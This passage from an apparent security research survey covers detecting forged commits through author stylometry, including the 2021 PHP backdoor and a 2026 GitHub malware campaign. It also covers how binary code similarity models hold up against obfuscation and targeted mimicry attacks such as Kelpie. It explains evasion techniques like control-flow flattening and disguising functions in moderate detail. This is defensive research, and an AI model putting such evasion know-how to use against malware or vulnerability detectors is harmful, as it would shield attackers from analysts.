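- s = ½ × (s_message + s_code) if ℓ is from 1,000 to 5,999
- s = s_code if ℓ is 6,000 or more

One way to combine a commit's message and code scores is to use only the message when the diff is small, only the code when it is large, and the average of the two in between. If a commit under Alice's name has a message at the 95th percentile and code at the 55th, it scores 95 with a 900-character diff, 75 with a 3,000-character diff, and 55 with a 7,000-character diff. The rule depends on size because a few lines of code give little evidence of who wrote them. When Ravich and Fire tested different sizes, messages outperformed code on diffs under 1,000 characters by up to 0.206, on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. On larger diffs the gap was at most 0.079. These results support ignoring code in small commits more strongly than ignoring messages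 in large ones.

The rule also loses much of the benefit of combining evidence, because outside the middle range only one channel counts, so an imitator has to match only that one.

Ravich and Fire also tried simpler rules. They took the 20 most active kernel developers, who had about 60,000 commits in total, and inserted one commit by someone else into each developer's record. The table gives the median number of genuine commits that the detector ranked as more suspicious than a planted one, so lower is better.

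| Rule | Planted commits under 1,000 characters | Planted commits of any size |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 81 | 82 |
| Code only | 886 | 184 |
| Average of both | 65 | 28 |
| Choice by diff size | 50 | 69 |

For small commits, the differences between the first, third and fourth rules are within the noise, since each run included only four to eleven planted commits. For commits of any size, the plain average did best, which is the study's clearest evidence that separate scores are worth combining. The planted commits were genuine commits attributed to the wrong author, and nobody had tried to make the code or the message look like the claimed author's.

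### The forged PHP commits of 2021

Ravich and Fire then ran the detector, without retraining, on two real attacks. In the first, on 28 March 2021, someone added two commits to the source code of PHP, a programming language for websites. One was in the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who founded the project, and the other in the name of Nikita Popov, one of its main maintainers. Both commits were disguised as typo fixes and inserted a backdoor that would let an attacker run code on any server with that version of PHP. The maintainers removed them before any release.

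The detector ranked 26,680 commits by 29 members of the project. It ranked 248 genuine commits above the first forgery and 274 above the second, so both forgeries were in the top 1.03% of the queue. A reviewer would have had to check roughly one commit in a hundred to find them, which is a tolerable amount of work for a project of that importance.

The detector scored both forged commits on their messages alone because each diff was 637 characters long. Ranking by code alone put 11,700 genuine commits above the first forgery and 13,622 above the second, which places both near the middle of the queue, as a random order would on average. Averaging the code and message scores put 2,305 genuine commits above the second forgery, compared with 605 for the raw message scores, so adding the code evidence made that forgery harder to find.

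The attacker made little effort to write like either victim. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reproduces the first commit. Its message describes a minor typo fix, but the diff adds eleven lines of code, including one with the text "REMOVETHIS: sold to zerodium, mid 2017". (Zerodium was a company that bought security flaws.) The attacker added a sign-off line in Lerdorf's name, but the detector discards such lines. PHP.Watch concluded that the attacker was not really trying to disguise the backdoor.

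Popov wrote to the PHP developers' mailing list that the attacker had logged in with passwords, possibly from a leaked database, and had tried three wrong usernames before finding Popov's. He withdrew the earlier explanation, reported by PHP.Watch, that the server had been broken into.

### The ForceMemo campaign of 2026

The second attack was much larger. In March 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials added malware to hundreds of Python projects on GitHub. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the attacker took the latest genuine commit in a project, appended the malware to one of its files, and overwrote the original commit, so that the project's history appeared unchanged.

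Ravich and Fire collected 62 of these forgeries from 40 projects but could score only 28, mostly because the people impersonated in the others had fewer than five earlier commits on record. Six people among the 28 had too little history in the project itself, so the researchers added those people's commits from other projects. They also shortened the comparison window from 20 commits to five. The longer window would have excluded nine of the 28 projects.

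The detector usually ranked the forgeries it could score near the top of a project's review queue. The median forgery had one genuine commit ranked above it, and the median share of the queue that a reviewer would have to read before reaching the forgery was 0.8%. In the worst case, the reviewer would have to read 126 of 300 commits, or 42%. In three other projects, the share was between 31% and 42%. In all four, the account's owner often uploaded large, irregular batches of files, so another strange upload did not stand out.

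The detector scored all 28 diffs on code alone because each had at least 6,664 characters. It had scored the PHP forgeries on messages alone, so neither incident tested the two kinds of evidence together.

The ForceMemo attacker did not copy anyone's style either. According to Sharma, the malware was the same everywhere and consisted of an encoded block of some 4,800 characters, with a few lines to unpack it and random 15-letter variable names. This is unlike the victims' code, but it is also unlike almost anything people write by hand, so a detector could flag it without much information about the particular victim. Sharma also found simpler signs, including one variable name shared by every project and commit dates that disagreed by up to nine years. Searching for either would have found these forgeries more easily, but only after somebody had noticed the campaign. A general detector could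 be used before anyone knew what to search for.

Accounts differ on whether the attacker kept the original commit messages. Sharma reports that the attacker preserved the original message, author and date, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes the same finding. Ravich and Fire state that the attacker replaced the message with a short, generic one such as "Update README.md". If Sharma is right, the messages were the victims' own, and comparing them with the victims' earlier messages could not have revealed a forgery. Scoring by message alone did perform worse, with a median of six genuine commits ranked ahead of the forgery.

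### What the incidents leave untested

The results for the two attacks show that stylometry can pick out an intruder who makes no attempt to write like the victim. This is useful because real intruders have evidently not tried imitation so far, but the results provide very little evidence about whether stylometry can detect it. Ravich and Fire call the planted commits an easiest-case test. They did not test attackers who copy a maintainer's style, take over an account gradually, or choose the size of a change with the detector in mind. They recommend using the system to rank commits for human review, not to block them automatically.

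Gradual takeover looks like a serious problem for any check against a person's own history. The detector compares each commit with the previous 20, so an intruder who got 20 harmless commits past reviewers would replace the whole comparison set with their own work. With the five-commit window used for ForceMemo, five would be enough. The first few would probably rank as suspicious, but a reviewer who looked at them would find nothing wrong with the code.

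AI assistants add further uncertainty. The commits run to June 2026, and Ravich and Fire did not try to identify those written with a language model's help. Two developers who let the same assistant write their messages would probably become harder to tell apart, and an intruder could use that assistant too.

Ravich and Fire argue that code is harder to imitate than messages, because forged code has to work and fit the rest of the project, whereas anyone can read a maintainer's old messages and copy them. Yet their rule relies on messages alone for small diffs, and an attacker can keep a diff small even more easily than copy messages. The PHP backdoor shows that 637 characters are enough to do serious damage. If the attacker had reused the wording of Lerdorf's real messages, the message score might well have looked normal. The code score would not have caught the forgeries either, since it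 put them near the middle of the queue.

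## Binary embeddings built to survive obfuscation

Compiling a program removes its comments and layout, and usually its names, so a binary similarity model has to compare the instructions, the jumps between them and the values they compute. Obfuscation tools change the instructions and jumps a great deal but the values much less, so the most robust models follow the values. *ORCAS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one such model. On code that had gone through three obfuscations at once, it scored 0.865 out of 1, while six of the seven other models scored below 0.15. Its main novelty, a relation between blocks called dominance, accounts for less than half of its lead over the seventh model.

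### From bytes to a similarity score

A disassembler such as IDA Pro or Ghidra finds where each function starts and decodes the bytes into instructions. It groups these into blocks that run from top to bottom without a jump and builds the control-flow graph from them. Many systems then lift the code, translating it into an intermediate form that is the same for every processor. Ghidra's version, P-code, breaks each instruction into simple operations with at most one output each. For instance, an x86 addition also implicitly sets status flags, which P-code lists as separate operations.

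ORCAS and its closest rival, HermesSim, turn the lifted code into a graph and feed it to a graph neural network. Each node u starts with a list of numbers h_u that represents its label, such as "subtract". In every round, the node collects messages from its neighbors and updates its numbers:

h_u(next) = GRU( h_u, sum over neighbors v of f(h_u, h_v, e_uv) ).

Here e_uv represents the kind of edge between u and v, f is a small neural network, and GRU is a learned rule for how much of the old numbers to keep. HermesSim runs six rounds, so each node ends up with information from nodes up to six steps away. A weighted average over all nodes then gives the function's embedding. The similarity score of two functions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings p and q:

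cos(p, q) = p·q / (|p| |q|).

The training loss is max(1 − m − cos, 0) for two versions of the same function and max(cos − m, 0) for two different functions, where m is a margin. With HermesSim's margin of 0.1, a matching pair has a loss of 0.3 at a cosine similarity of 0.6 and zero at 0.95, while a non-matching pair has a loss of 0.3 at 0.4.

He, Lin and colleagues introduced HermesSim in *Code is not Natural Language* (2024). They report that lifting 1,000 functions took 3.2 seconds on one processor core and embedding them took 0.35 seconds on a graphics card. Fan and colleagues measured much longer times for the same model, 2.8 seconds per 100 functions on ordinary code and 33 seconds on obfuscated code.

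### Three obfuscations on a four-block function

This function compiles, without optimization, into four blocks:

```c
int f(int n) {
    int r;
    if (n > 10)        // block A
        r = n - 10;    // block B
    else
        r = n + 5;     // block C
    return r * 2;      // block D
}
```

The jumps are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D. One block dominates another if every path from the function's entry to the second block passes through the first. A therefore dominates B, C and D, but B does not dominate D, because a path can go through C instead. One block post-dominates another if every path from the second block to the exit passes through the first, so D post-dominates A, B and C.

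Instruction substitution replaces simple operations with equivalent complicated ones. For example, `n + 5` becomes `(n ^ 5) + 2 * (n & 5)`, which adds the numbers without their carries and then adds the carries. The blocks and jumps don't change.

Bogus control flow adds branches that the program never takes. A tool might put a new block P in front of block B, where P checks whether `n * (n + 1)` is even. This is always true, so the program always goes on to B. If the check failed, the program would go to a junk copy of B and then to B itself.

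Control-flow flattening removes the visible order of the blocks. A loop with a `switch` statement, called the dispatcher, picks the next block according to a state variable:

```c
int f(int n) {
    int r, state = 1;
    while (1) {
        switch (state) {
        case 1: state = n > 10 ? 2 : 3; break;   // A
        case 2: r = n - 10; state = 4; break;    // B
        case 3: r = n + 5;  state = 4; break;    // C
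        case 4: return r * 2;                    // D
        }
    }
}
```

Every block now returns to the dispatcher, which can apparently jump to any of them. A tool that doesn't track the value of `state` has to assume that B might run before A, so A no longer dominates B.

| Relation | Instruction substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of instructions | changes within blocks | junk between real blocks | changes, with dispatcher code added |
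| The four jumps | all survive | A→B disappears | all disappear |
| Data flow from `n` through `r` to the result | survives, with extra steps | survives, with junk beside it | survives, with false routes added |
| A dominates B, C and D | survives | survives | disappears |
| D post-dominates A, B and C | survives | survives | survives |

If a tool leaves the first block in front of the dispatcher, that block still dominates every other block, but the dominance relations among the blocks inside the `switch` disappear.

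### How the models score

Wang, Li and colleagues compiled four common Unix programs with and without Obfuscator-LLVM, a tool that offers all three obfuscations. The models had to match each obfuscated function to its original, with 100 false pairs for every true one. The measure was PR-AUC, which averages precision (the share of claimed matches that are real) over all levels of recall (the share of real matches found). Random guessing would score about 0.01.

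Fan and colleagues tested some of the same models on code obfuscated with Obfuscator-LLVM, Hikari and Tigress. The last column gives their results as ordinary AUC.

| Model | Input | Bogus control flow | Flattening | Substitution | All three | AUC, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asm2Vec | walks through the control-flow graph | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.67 |
| SAFE | instructions as text | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 0.053 | 0.92 |
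| jTrans | instructions as text, with jumps | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.481 | 0.021 | – |
| GMN | control-flow graph | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.533 | 0.144 | – |
| HermesSim | graph of dependencies | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.764 | 1.00 |
| ORCAS | dependencies and dominance | 0.921 | 0.939 | 0.966 | 0.865 | – |

SAFE looks good by one measure and almost useless by the other, partly because AUC ignores how rare true matches are. With 100 true pairs and 10,000 false ones, a threshold that accepts 90 of the true pairs and 1% of the false ones is excellent by AUC, but 100 of the 190 claimed matches are wrong. An analyst searching a router's software faces many more false candidates than that.

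The studies also trained their models differently. Fan and colleagues trained every model except Trex, which was already pretrained, on obfuscated code from other projects. The ORCAS dataset mixes ordinary programs with Obfuscator-LLVM's output, so its models probably learned from the same tool they faced in the test. Neither comparison shows how the models would handle an obfuscator missing from their training. Fan and colleagues also left out virtualization, which replaces a function with an interpreter for a custom instruction set.

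### Walks, traces and values

Asm2Vec (2019) follows random paths through a function's control-flow graph and learns an embedding for the function from the instruction sequences along them, much as language models of the time learned embeddings for paragraphs. In the four-block function, the possible paths are A, B, D and A, C, D. After flattening, a random path might be dispatcher, C, dispatcher, A, dispatcher, B, an order that never occurs when the program runs. Asm2Vec does no better than guessing on flattened code.

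Trex instead learns from execution. It trains a language-model-style network on short traces of how instructions change values, including traces from code that the system forces to run regardless of branch conditions. This is a reasonable defense because `n - 10` and `n + (-10)` produce the same value. But in the test by Fan and colleagues, Trex reached an AUC of only 0.75 on obfuscated code, below the 0.78 of FCatalog, a hashing method that uses no machine learning. The comparison is slightly unfair because Trex was not trained on that data. Trex is also slow, taking 39 seconds per 100 functions, compared with 0.33 seconds for SAFE.

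A newer design, *VSIM* (Wang and Lin, 2026), compares functions using the values it extracts from registers and memory. Wang and Lin argue that earlier value-based systems ignored much useful information because they considered only values that stay the same under every compiler setting. In the four-block function, an input of 12 produces 2 and then 4, however the blocks are arranged. Flattening adds the state variable's values (1, 2 and 4), so a value-based system still has to distinguish the program's values from the obfuscator's.

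### Giving control flow less weight

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*, examined how much 11 models depend on the control-flow graph. They made 1,000 variants of each of 5,000 functions by deleting random instructions, then fitted a simple model to the resulting changes in similarity. The graph's shape mattered more than any type of instruction for the eight models that use the graph, but not for the other three, SAFE, Trex and jTrans.

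The tool DeltaCFG makes the control-flow graphs of any two functions identical without changing what either function does. It pairs up their blocks, starting from the entry, and adds empty blocks and never-taken branches wherever one function lacks a block or branch that the other has. The method can also make two versions of one function look different.

One test used only the cases in which each model had already picked the right match from 16 candidates. After DeltaCFG changed the query function's graph, the eight graph-based models got 32–63% of those cases wrong, and the other three got 1.1–1.4% wrong.

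Part of the problem was the training data, in which pairs with identical graphs came from the same function 28 to 42 times as often as from different functions. A model that treated identical graphs as proof of a match would be correct about 97% of the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore made 50,000 pairs of different functions with identical graphs and used them to continue training six of the models.

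This improved the results on ordinary code. The share of searches that put the right function first among 32 candidates rose by 0.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model, while the same extra training without the new pairs changed it by at most 0.3 points. Robustness improved less consistently. On code with split blocks and sometimes added branches, the error rate among 16 candidates fell from 47% to 23% for GraphEmb but only from 52% to 48% for XBA. Those changes to the code were random, and an attacker who rewrites code to match a chosen function, as in *Attacking the First-Principle*, would be harder to defend against.

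A model that ignores the control-flow graph can still fail on obfuscated code. DeltaCFG hardly affected SAFE and jTrans, but both scored below 0.1 on Obfuscator-LLVM's bogus control flow and flattening in the ORCAS comparison. DeltaCFG adds empty blocks and leaves the original instructions almost untouched, whereas Obfuscator-LLVM also adds many junk instructions, which disrupt any model that treats code as text.

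### Graphs of data, control and effects

HermesSim replaces the control-flow graph with a graph of dependencies. It has three kinds of edge:

- A data edge connects an operation to the one that produced its input.
- A control edge represents a jump.
- An effect edge records that two operations must stay in order because both may touch the same memory, such as a write followed by a call to another function.

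Instructions with no such connection may move freely, as they do when a compiler rearranges code.

In the four-block function, `n` feeds the comparison, the subtraction and the addition. The subtraction and the addition feed a merge node, which feeds the multiplication. The variable `r` has no node. HermesSim removes registers and stack slots that only hold a value between two operations, because the compiler's choice of register has no bearing on what the function does.

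He, Lin and colleagues added these features one at a time. The test was to find a function among 10,000 candidates when the processor, compiler and settings could all differ.

| Graph | Right function first (%) | Nodes per function | Embedding time per 1,000 functions (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph with learned block features | 33.7 | 31 | 0.14 |
| Data edges only | 37.4 | 428 | 0.20 |
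| Control edges added | 38.6 | 428 | 0.25 |
| Effect edges added | 40.1 | 428 | 0.27 |
| Instructions split into operations and operands | 41.3 | 803 | 0.54 |
| Temporary storage removed (HermesSim) | 43.8 | 543 | 0.35 |

Data flow alone outperforms the control-flow graph, and adding jumps to it gains only 1.2 points. This is promising for obfuscated code, where the jumps are the least reliable part, although the experiment used ordinary compiled programs. Removing temporary storage gave the largest gain of the last three steps and cut the embedding time by a third.

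HermesSim has 388,000 parameters, compared with 62 million for Trex and 88 million for jTrans. Because the graph already contains the dependencies, the network doesn't need to learn them from millions of examples.

However, the graph does not capture everything a function does. On independent solutions to the same contest problem, which can have quite different dependencies, HermesSim had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.86 for SAFE.

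### Dominance in place of jumps

ORCAS keeps the data and effect edges but removes the jumps. It adds a node for each block, edges from each block to its operations, and edges between each block and its nearest dominator and nearest post-dominator. In the four-block function, the dominance edges run from A to B, C and D, and the post-dominance edges run from D to A, B and C. A and D are therefore direct neighbors, although no jump connects them.

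To support this design, Wang, Li and colleagues measured how much obfuscation changes each structure. They took about 1,800 functions obfuscated with both bogus control flow and flattening, and counted the fewest nodes and edges that must be added, deleted or relabelled to turn the original structure into the obfuscated one. For functions with up to 50 blocks, the control-flow graph needed 207 edits on average and the tree of dominance relations needed 162. For functions with more than 150 blocks, the averages were 1,084 for the graph and 828 for the tree.

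Dominance is therefore 20–24% more stable than control flow, but it still changes considerably. Some of the difference may come from size, because a dominator tree with n blocks has only n − 1 edges, while a control-flow graph usually has more edges to edit.

Wang, Li and colleagues also give an example in which a block v2 still dominates v3, v4 and v5 after both obfuscations. This is possible only if some of the function's structure stayed outside the dispatcher. Under full flattening, v2 and v3 would be cases of the same dispatcher, which could apparently jump straight to v3 without going through v2, so v2 would not dominate v3.

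When the researchers removed dominance and kept everything else, the PR-AUC fell by 1.7% under bogus control flow, 1.7% under flattening, 1.6% under instruction substitution and 4.0% under all three. Substitution doesn't change control flow, yet dominance helped almost as much there as under flattening, so its value does not seem to come mainly from resisting flattening. The reduced model also had no jumps, so its blocks were connected only through their instructions. The experiment therefore shows that some relation between blocks is better than none, but not that dominance is better than jumps.

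Wang, Li and colleagues report that ORCAS beat HermesSim by an average of 12.1% with all three obfuscations. Their table gives 0.865 for ORCAS and 0.764 for HermesSim, a difference of 10.1 points. The gains they report for the single obfuscations (4.3, 4.7 and 2.3) match the differences in points, so the 12.1 is probably a slip. Without dominance, ORCAS would still lead HermesSim by about six points. That remaining lead could come from dropping the jumps, adding the block nodes or simplifying operands differently, and the study does not separate these.

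ORCAS also outperformed HermesSim when searching a pool of candidates that varied in processor, compiler setting and obfuscation. It ranked the right function first 95% of the time among 10 candidates and 65% of the time among 2,000, compared with 91% and 56% for HermesSim.

A more realistic test used eight known security flaws. For each, the researchers built ten versions of the affected program, covering two processors and five choices of obfuscation. They then searched all the functions, which numbered between 18,719 and 57,673, for the ten copies of the vulnerable one. The query was a copy with all three obfuscations, and the score was the share of the ten copies that appeared in the first ten results. In its best case, a flaw in the image library OpenJPEG, ORCAS found all ten, and Wang, Li and colleagues put its advantage over HermesSim at 43%. The query appears to be one of the ten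 copies, which would guarantee every model at least one easy hit.

### Cleaning the code before embedding

Simplifying compiled code is the counterpart of normalizing source code. It loses little useful information when it removes only details the compiler chose. ORCAS, for example, reduces memory addresses and stack positions to a single label each, because their values change with every build. It keeps constants such as 10 and 5 because they affect what a function computes. It also keeps the names of standard library functions, which survive obfuscation because the program needs them to find the library at run time. Those names are valuable evidence, but only for functions that call the library.

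Obfuscation adds instructions that simple relabelling cannot remove, so some systems also simplify the code. Wang, Li and colleagues describe VulHawk, which runs compiler-style optimizations on the intermediate form before embedding. An optimizer can turn `n + (-10)` back into `n - 10`. Bogus control flow is harder to undo, because the optimizer must first prove that a condition is always true, and an obfuscator can choose conditions that are hard to prove. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that such models still lose much of their accuracy when complex instructions replace simple ones.

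Deobfuscation tries to restore the original structure. For flattened code, this means working out which state follows which, then replacing the dispatcher with direct jumps. In the four-block example, the assignments to `state` show the order. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) uses language models to deobfuscate code with flattening, never-taken branches or both, and finds the combination significantly more complex than either technique alone. A wrong reconstruction would give the similarity model a function that behaves differently from the original, which might be worse than giving it the obfuscated code. Neither HermesSim nor ORCAS includes a deobfuscation step.

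All of this depends on the disassembler finding the jumps. With an indirect jump, the program computes the destination as it runs, so the instruction doesn't show it. *Execution Divergence Graphs* (2026) studied the effect on fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on many generated inputs. On a password checker obfuscated by flattening, a fuzzer guided by control-flow information from compile time still beat an unguided one, but it stopped working when the checker used indirect jumps.

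He, Lin and colleagues call the recovery of indirect jumps an open problem. If the tool misses them, it may leave whole blocks out of the function, and those blocks will then be missing from the data flow and dominance relations too. Fan and colleagues' data did include indirect branches, but HermesSim still scored 1.00 on the whole set, so it evidently handled the amount of missing information there.

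### Comparing whole programs

An analyst checking whether an entire program is a variant of known malware can tolerate mistakes on single functions, and *KEENHash* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. It uses Ghidra to decompile each function into approximate C, then computes an embedding for each function with a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 40.5 million pairs of source functions and their decompiled versions.

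To avoid comparing every function with every other, Liu, Tang and colleagues sorted 56 million open-source functions into groups of similar ones. Their method, KEENHash, assigns each function in a new program to the nearest group and records which groups occur. It compresses this record into 8 kilobytes (65,536 bits), whatever the program's size. The similarity of two programs is the number of groups they share divided by the number that occur in either.

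Suppose a program has 200 functions, each in a different group, and obfuscation moves 30 of them into groups that the original doesn't use. The two versions share 170 of 230 groups, so their similarity is 0.74. Unrelated programs would normally share far fewer, so the match would still stand out.

Liu, Tang and colleagues also tried averaging the embeddings of all functions, giving more weight to longer functions and those with more text strings. The average worked better than the groups on programs that reuse a lot of common code, but worse on obfuscated programs, perhaps partly because obfuscation makes functions longer, which distorts the weights.

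Across 202,305 programs, KEENHash outperformed four earlier methods by at least 23%. It made 5.3 billion comparisons in under 400 seconds, while the faster of two function-matching tools would need 56 days. It does not work on packed programs, which store their code compressed and unpack it only when they run, unless the packing is easy to undo. A malware author can therefore defeat it with a packer that is hard to undo, without changing any functions.

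## Targeted mimicry of binary functions and the effect of retraining

HermesSim separated true matches from false ones with an AUC of 1.00 on the obfuscated code that Fan and colleagues collected. Against Kelpie, an attack that disguises one compiled function as another, its AUC was 0.42, the best result of eight models. *Attacking the First-Principle*, which introduces Kelpie, also retrained three of the models on disguised functions. One clearly improved, but the results for the other two are mixed, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

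### Hidden, or mistaken for something else

An obfuscation tool makes a function look less like the original without making it resemble any particular other function. Suppose an analyst accepts a match when a model's similarity score is at least 0.6. An ordinary copy of a flawed library function scores 0.95 against the original and about 0.2 against everything else. Obfuscation might lower the 0.95 to 0.4. The analyst then gets no match, but the original can still rank first because everything else scores about 0.2. An imitator lowers the score against the original and also raises the score against a chosen target function. If the target scores 0.7, it ranks first and the analyst accepts the wrong match.

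The Kelpie study sorts attacks into four outcomes. With the threshold of 0.6, they look like this:

| Score against the original | Score against the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Failure: the model accepts only the original |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Confusion: the model accepts both |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Evasion: the model accepts neither |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Mimicry: the model accepts only the target |

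Mimicry is therefore an imitation attack that also hides the original, which is harder than either alone.

To see whether ordinary obfuscation could produce mimicry by accident, the researchers ran Obfuscator-LLVM's three obfuscations on the same functions and compared the results with randomly chosen targets. The models failed to match most of the obfuscated functions to their originals, with AUCs only slightly above 0.5, but they almost never matched one to a target. HermesSim did much better on obfuscated code in the earlier comparisons, probably because its training data there included such code, whereas here the researchers trained the models only on the output of ordinary compilers.

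### Eight models and no queries

Kelpie rewrites a function so that it resembles a chosen target in its control flow and mix of instructions but still behaves like the original. It does this without querying the model under attack or knowing anything about its design or training data.

The test used 1,730 functions from 13 popular C projects, such as OpenSSL and Git. Half were functions to disguise and half were targets, which gave about 10,000 disguised functions. The models searched a collection that contained an ordinary compiled copy of every original. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.85 for Zeek and at least 0.98 for the others, and no model misidentified an original as a target.

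AUC here is the chance that a disguised function's score with its original is higher than a disguised function's score with its target. When AUC is below 0.5, the score with the target is usually higher. The last three columns of the table are percentages.

| Model | Input | AUC under attack | Mimicry, pair by pair | Mimicry, top ten of a search | Original still in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
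| Asm2Vec | walks through the control-flow graph | 0.20 | 55 | 46 | 49 |
| CLAP | instructions, trained with descriptions of the source code | 0.40 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| GGSNN | control-flow graph | 0.35 | 32 | 43 | 17 |
| GMN | control-flow graph | 0.39 | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| HermesSim | graph of dependencies | 0.42 | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| jTrans | instructions, with jumps | 0.32 | 36 | 44 | 34 |
| Trex | instructions, pretrained on execution traces | 0.28 | 34 | 57 | 23 |
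| Zeek | short chains of dependent operations | 0.10 | 74 | 65 | 11 |

Mimicry succeeded about 40% of the time on average and least often against HermesSim, at 25%. But HermesSim's resistance came largely from failing to retrieve the function at all, since in 66% of its searches the top ten results contained neither the original nor the target. The original appeared in the top ten only 15% of the time, compared with 82% when the only difference was the compiler's optimization setting. This is tolerable for an analyst who fears wrong accusations but bad for one searching for copies of a flawed function.

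The researchers also tested the case that worries maintainers most, in which a function with a known flaw is altered to resemble its own patched version. They took 60 such functions from FFmpeg, Tcpdump and OpenSSL. Depending on the model, 24–35% passed as patched. The rate was 26% for VulSeeker, a model built to find vulnerable functions, which had made no mistakes without the attack. HermesSim, at 29%, was no better than the rest. The researchers write that every model was accurate on these functions before the attack, but they report AUCs of 0.56 for Zeek and 0.68 for Trex at that stage. A patch may add a single check, so these two models already had little ability to tell the versions apart.

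### What the models were relying on

The researchers also tested the two kinds of resemblance separately. When the attack imitated only the target's control flow, it had no effect in 90% of searches with HermesSim and 93% with Trex, meaning that the top ten results contained the original function and not the target. With GGSNN, which takes the control-flow graph as its input, the same attack succeeded in 35% of searches, close to the full attack's 43%.

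Averaged over the eight models, mimicry in searches succeeded about 10% of the time when only control flow was altered, 11% when only the instruction mix was altered, and 42% when both were. Altering only the instruction mix made the original functions harder to find than altering only control flow. HermesSim ranked the original in its top ten for 48% of functions with an altered instruction mix, compared with 93% of those with altered control flow.

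This partly supports the designs in the previous section. Following data dependencies or learning from execution traces counters the easiest attack, which changes only the control flow, but an attacker can still add computations whose results are never used. The study recommends better analysis of data flow and of liveness, meaning whether the program will ever use a value it has computed. A model that discarded unused computations would be exposed to less forged evidence, and this would extend HermesSim's existing removal of temporary storage.

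The choice of threshold matters too. In the pair-by-pair test with altered control flow, HermesSim rejected both the original and the target every time, even though it nearly always scored originals higher (AUC 0.94). The threshold was apparently too strict for altered code, and a ranked list would have been much more useful to the analyst.

In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied eight semantics-preserving transformations to 620 programs and tested six models on the resulting 9,565 variants. They conclude that robustness depends on how a model preprocesses code, on its architecture and on the features it uses. The models fail on different inputs, which supports this conclusion.

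BinShot, a language-model-style network that ignores the control-flow graph, recognised 97% of matching functions before the tool changed the order of their blocks and 4% afterwards. Genius and Gemini, which use the graph, lost only about five percentage points. On flattened code, however, Genius fell from 95% to 28% and Gemini from 91% to 29%, while BinShot still performed fairly well. Asm2Vec lost only 19 points to flattening, far better than in the ORCAS comparison, where true matches were much rarer.

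Preprocessing matters partly because several models read only a limited amount of each function. SAFE reads at most 512 instructions, Trex 250 tokens and BinShot 256. Code inserted at the start of a function counts toward this limit, so less of the genuine code may reach the model.

Uhm and colleagues also ran an imitation attack on BinShot that used the model's scores to choose which instructions to add. With at most 20 added instructions, it succeeded in 79% of cases, averaged over ten targets (the 98.3% in their text is the best of the ten). With 100, it almost always succeeded. The same disguised functions produced false matches much less often in other models, about 14% of the time in Trex and about 3% in Genius.

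This seems to support using a second model of a different type, which helps against an attacker who tunes a disguise to one model. Kelpie isn't tuned to any model, though, and it worked to some extent on all eight. As with combined evidence about authors, how much a second model helps depends on how often both models fail on the same function. The Kelpie study doesn't show this because it reports each model separately.

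### Attackers who can query the model

In *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker unlimited queries but no other knowledge of the model. They attacked eight models with two goals, hiding and imitation, using 1,000 functions for each. Hiding succeeded 95.8% of the time and imitation 57.1%.

Each function had four compiled versions in the collection, and the rates give partial credit for each version that the attack moved out of the top results or, for imitation, into them. The rates cover all the functions tested, including those the model already handled badly. In about a third of the hiding tests, at least one version was outside the top ten before the attack. Even so, the attack clearly did damage, cutting the average share of matching versions in the top ten of 128 candidates from 86% to 4%.

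Kelpie's 40% is not directly comparable with the 57%, because Capozzi and colleagues count an imitation as successful even if the original is still among the results. By that looser standard, Kelpie put the target in the top ten about 60% of the time, in a collection of about 1,700 functions. The tests differ in too many other ways for more than a rough comparison, but the results give no evidence that an attacker needs to query the model.

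The attacker in their study needs the similarity score, so a service that returned only "match" or "no match" would be harder to attack. The imitations also transferred poorly from one model to another. Both facts help against attackers who query the model, but they do little against Kelpie.

Their main advice is to weigh robustness against performance when choosing a model, since a good score on clean code does not imply robustness. Of the eight models, Gemini found the fewest matching versions on clean code (71%) but the most under attack (7%), while SAFE fell from 94% to 2%. The advice is sound, but it helps little when even the most robust model finds only 7% of matching versions under attack.

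### Retraining on disguised functions

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. Kelpie's developers took 5,000 functions from the original training data and disguised each as a randomly chosen target. They then trained GMN, HermesSim and Zeek for five more epochs (passes through the data), with batches that were half clean and half disguised. They chose these three models because they work in different ways. They also wanted to include CLAP, but its training code was not available.

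The study reports only changes. The table adds them to the rates before retraining, and all figures are percentages of searches with disguised functions.

| Model | Original in top ten | Target in top ten | Mimicry in top ten | Mimicry in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | 40 → 50 | 57 → 13 | 39 → 5 | 26 → 2 |
| HermesSim | 15 → 76 | 28 → 29 | 18 → 10 | 11 → 17 |
| Zeek | 11 → 14 | 72 → 56 | 65 → 41 | 22 → 9 |

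GMN's resistance to imitation improved the most. Its top-ten mimicry rate fell by 34 points, mainly because the model stopped ranking targets highly. It still missed the original function in half of the searches, so hiding a function remained easy.

Retraining had almost the opposite effect on HermesSim. It found the originals far more often, but the targets stayed where they were in the rankings, and in roughly 19% of searches the top ten contained both. The first result was the original 61% of the time, up from 1%, but it was also the target slightly more often than before. The researchers conclude that HermesSim memorised particular functions better without becoming robust to imitation.

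Zeek hardly improved at finding the original functions. Its mimicry rate fell, but it still ranked the target in the top ten for more than half of the disguised functions.

Even GMN's result may overstate its robustness, because the 5,000 training functions imitated targets from the same set of about 850 that the test used. The retrained models had therefore already seen those targets paired with functions that imitated them. The study doesn't test targets from outside the set, which an attacker could choose, or other attacks. RoPGen's training worked mostly against the attack that had produced its examples. In *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training of binary models likewise stays tied to the patterns it has seen and may not carry over to new attacks.

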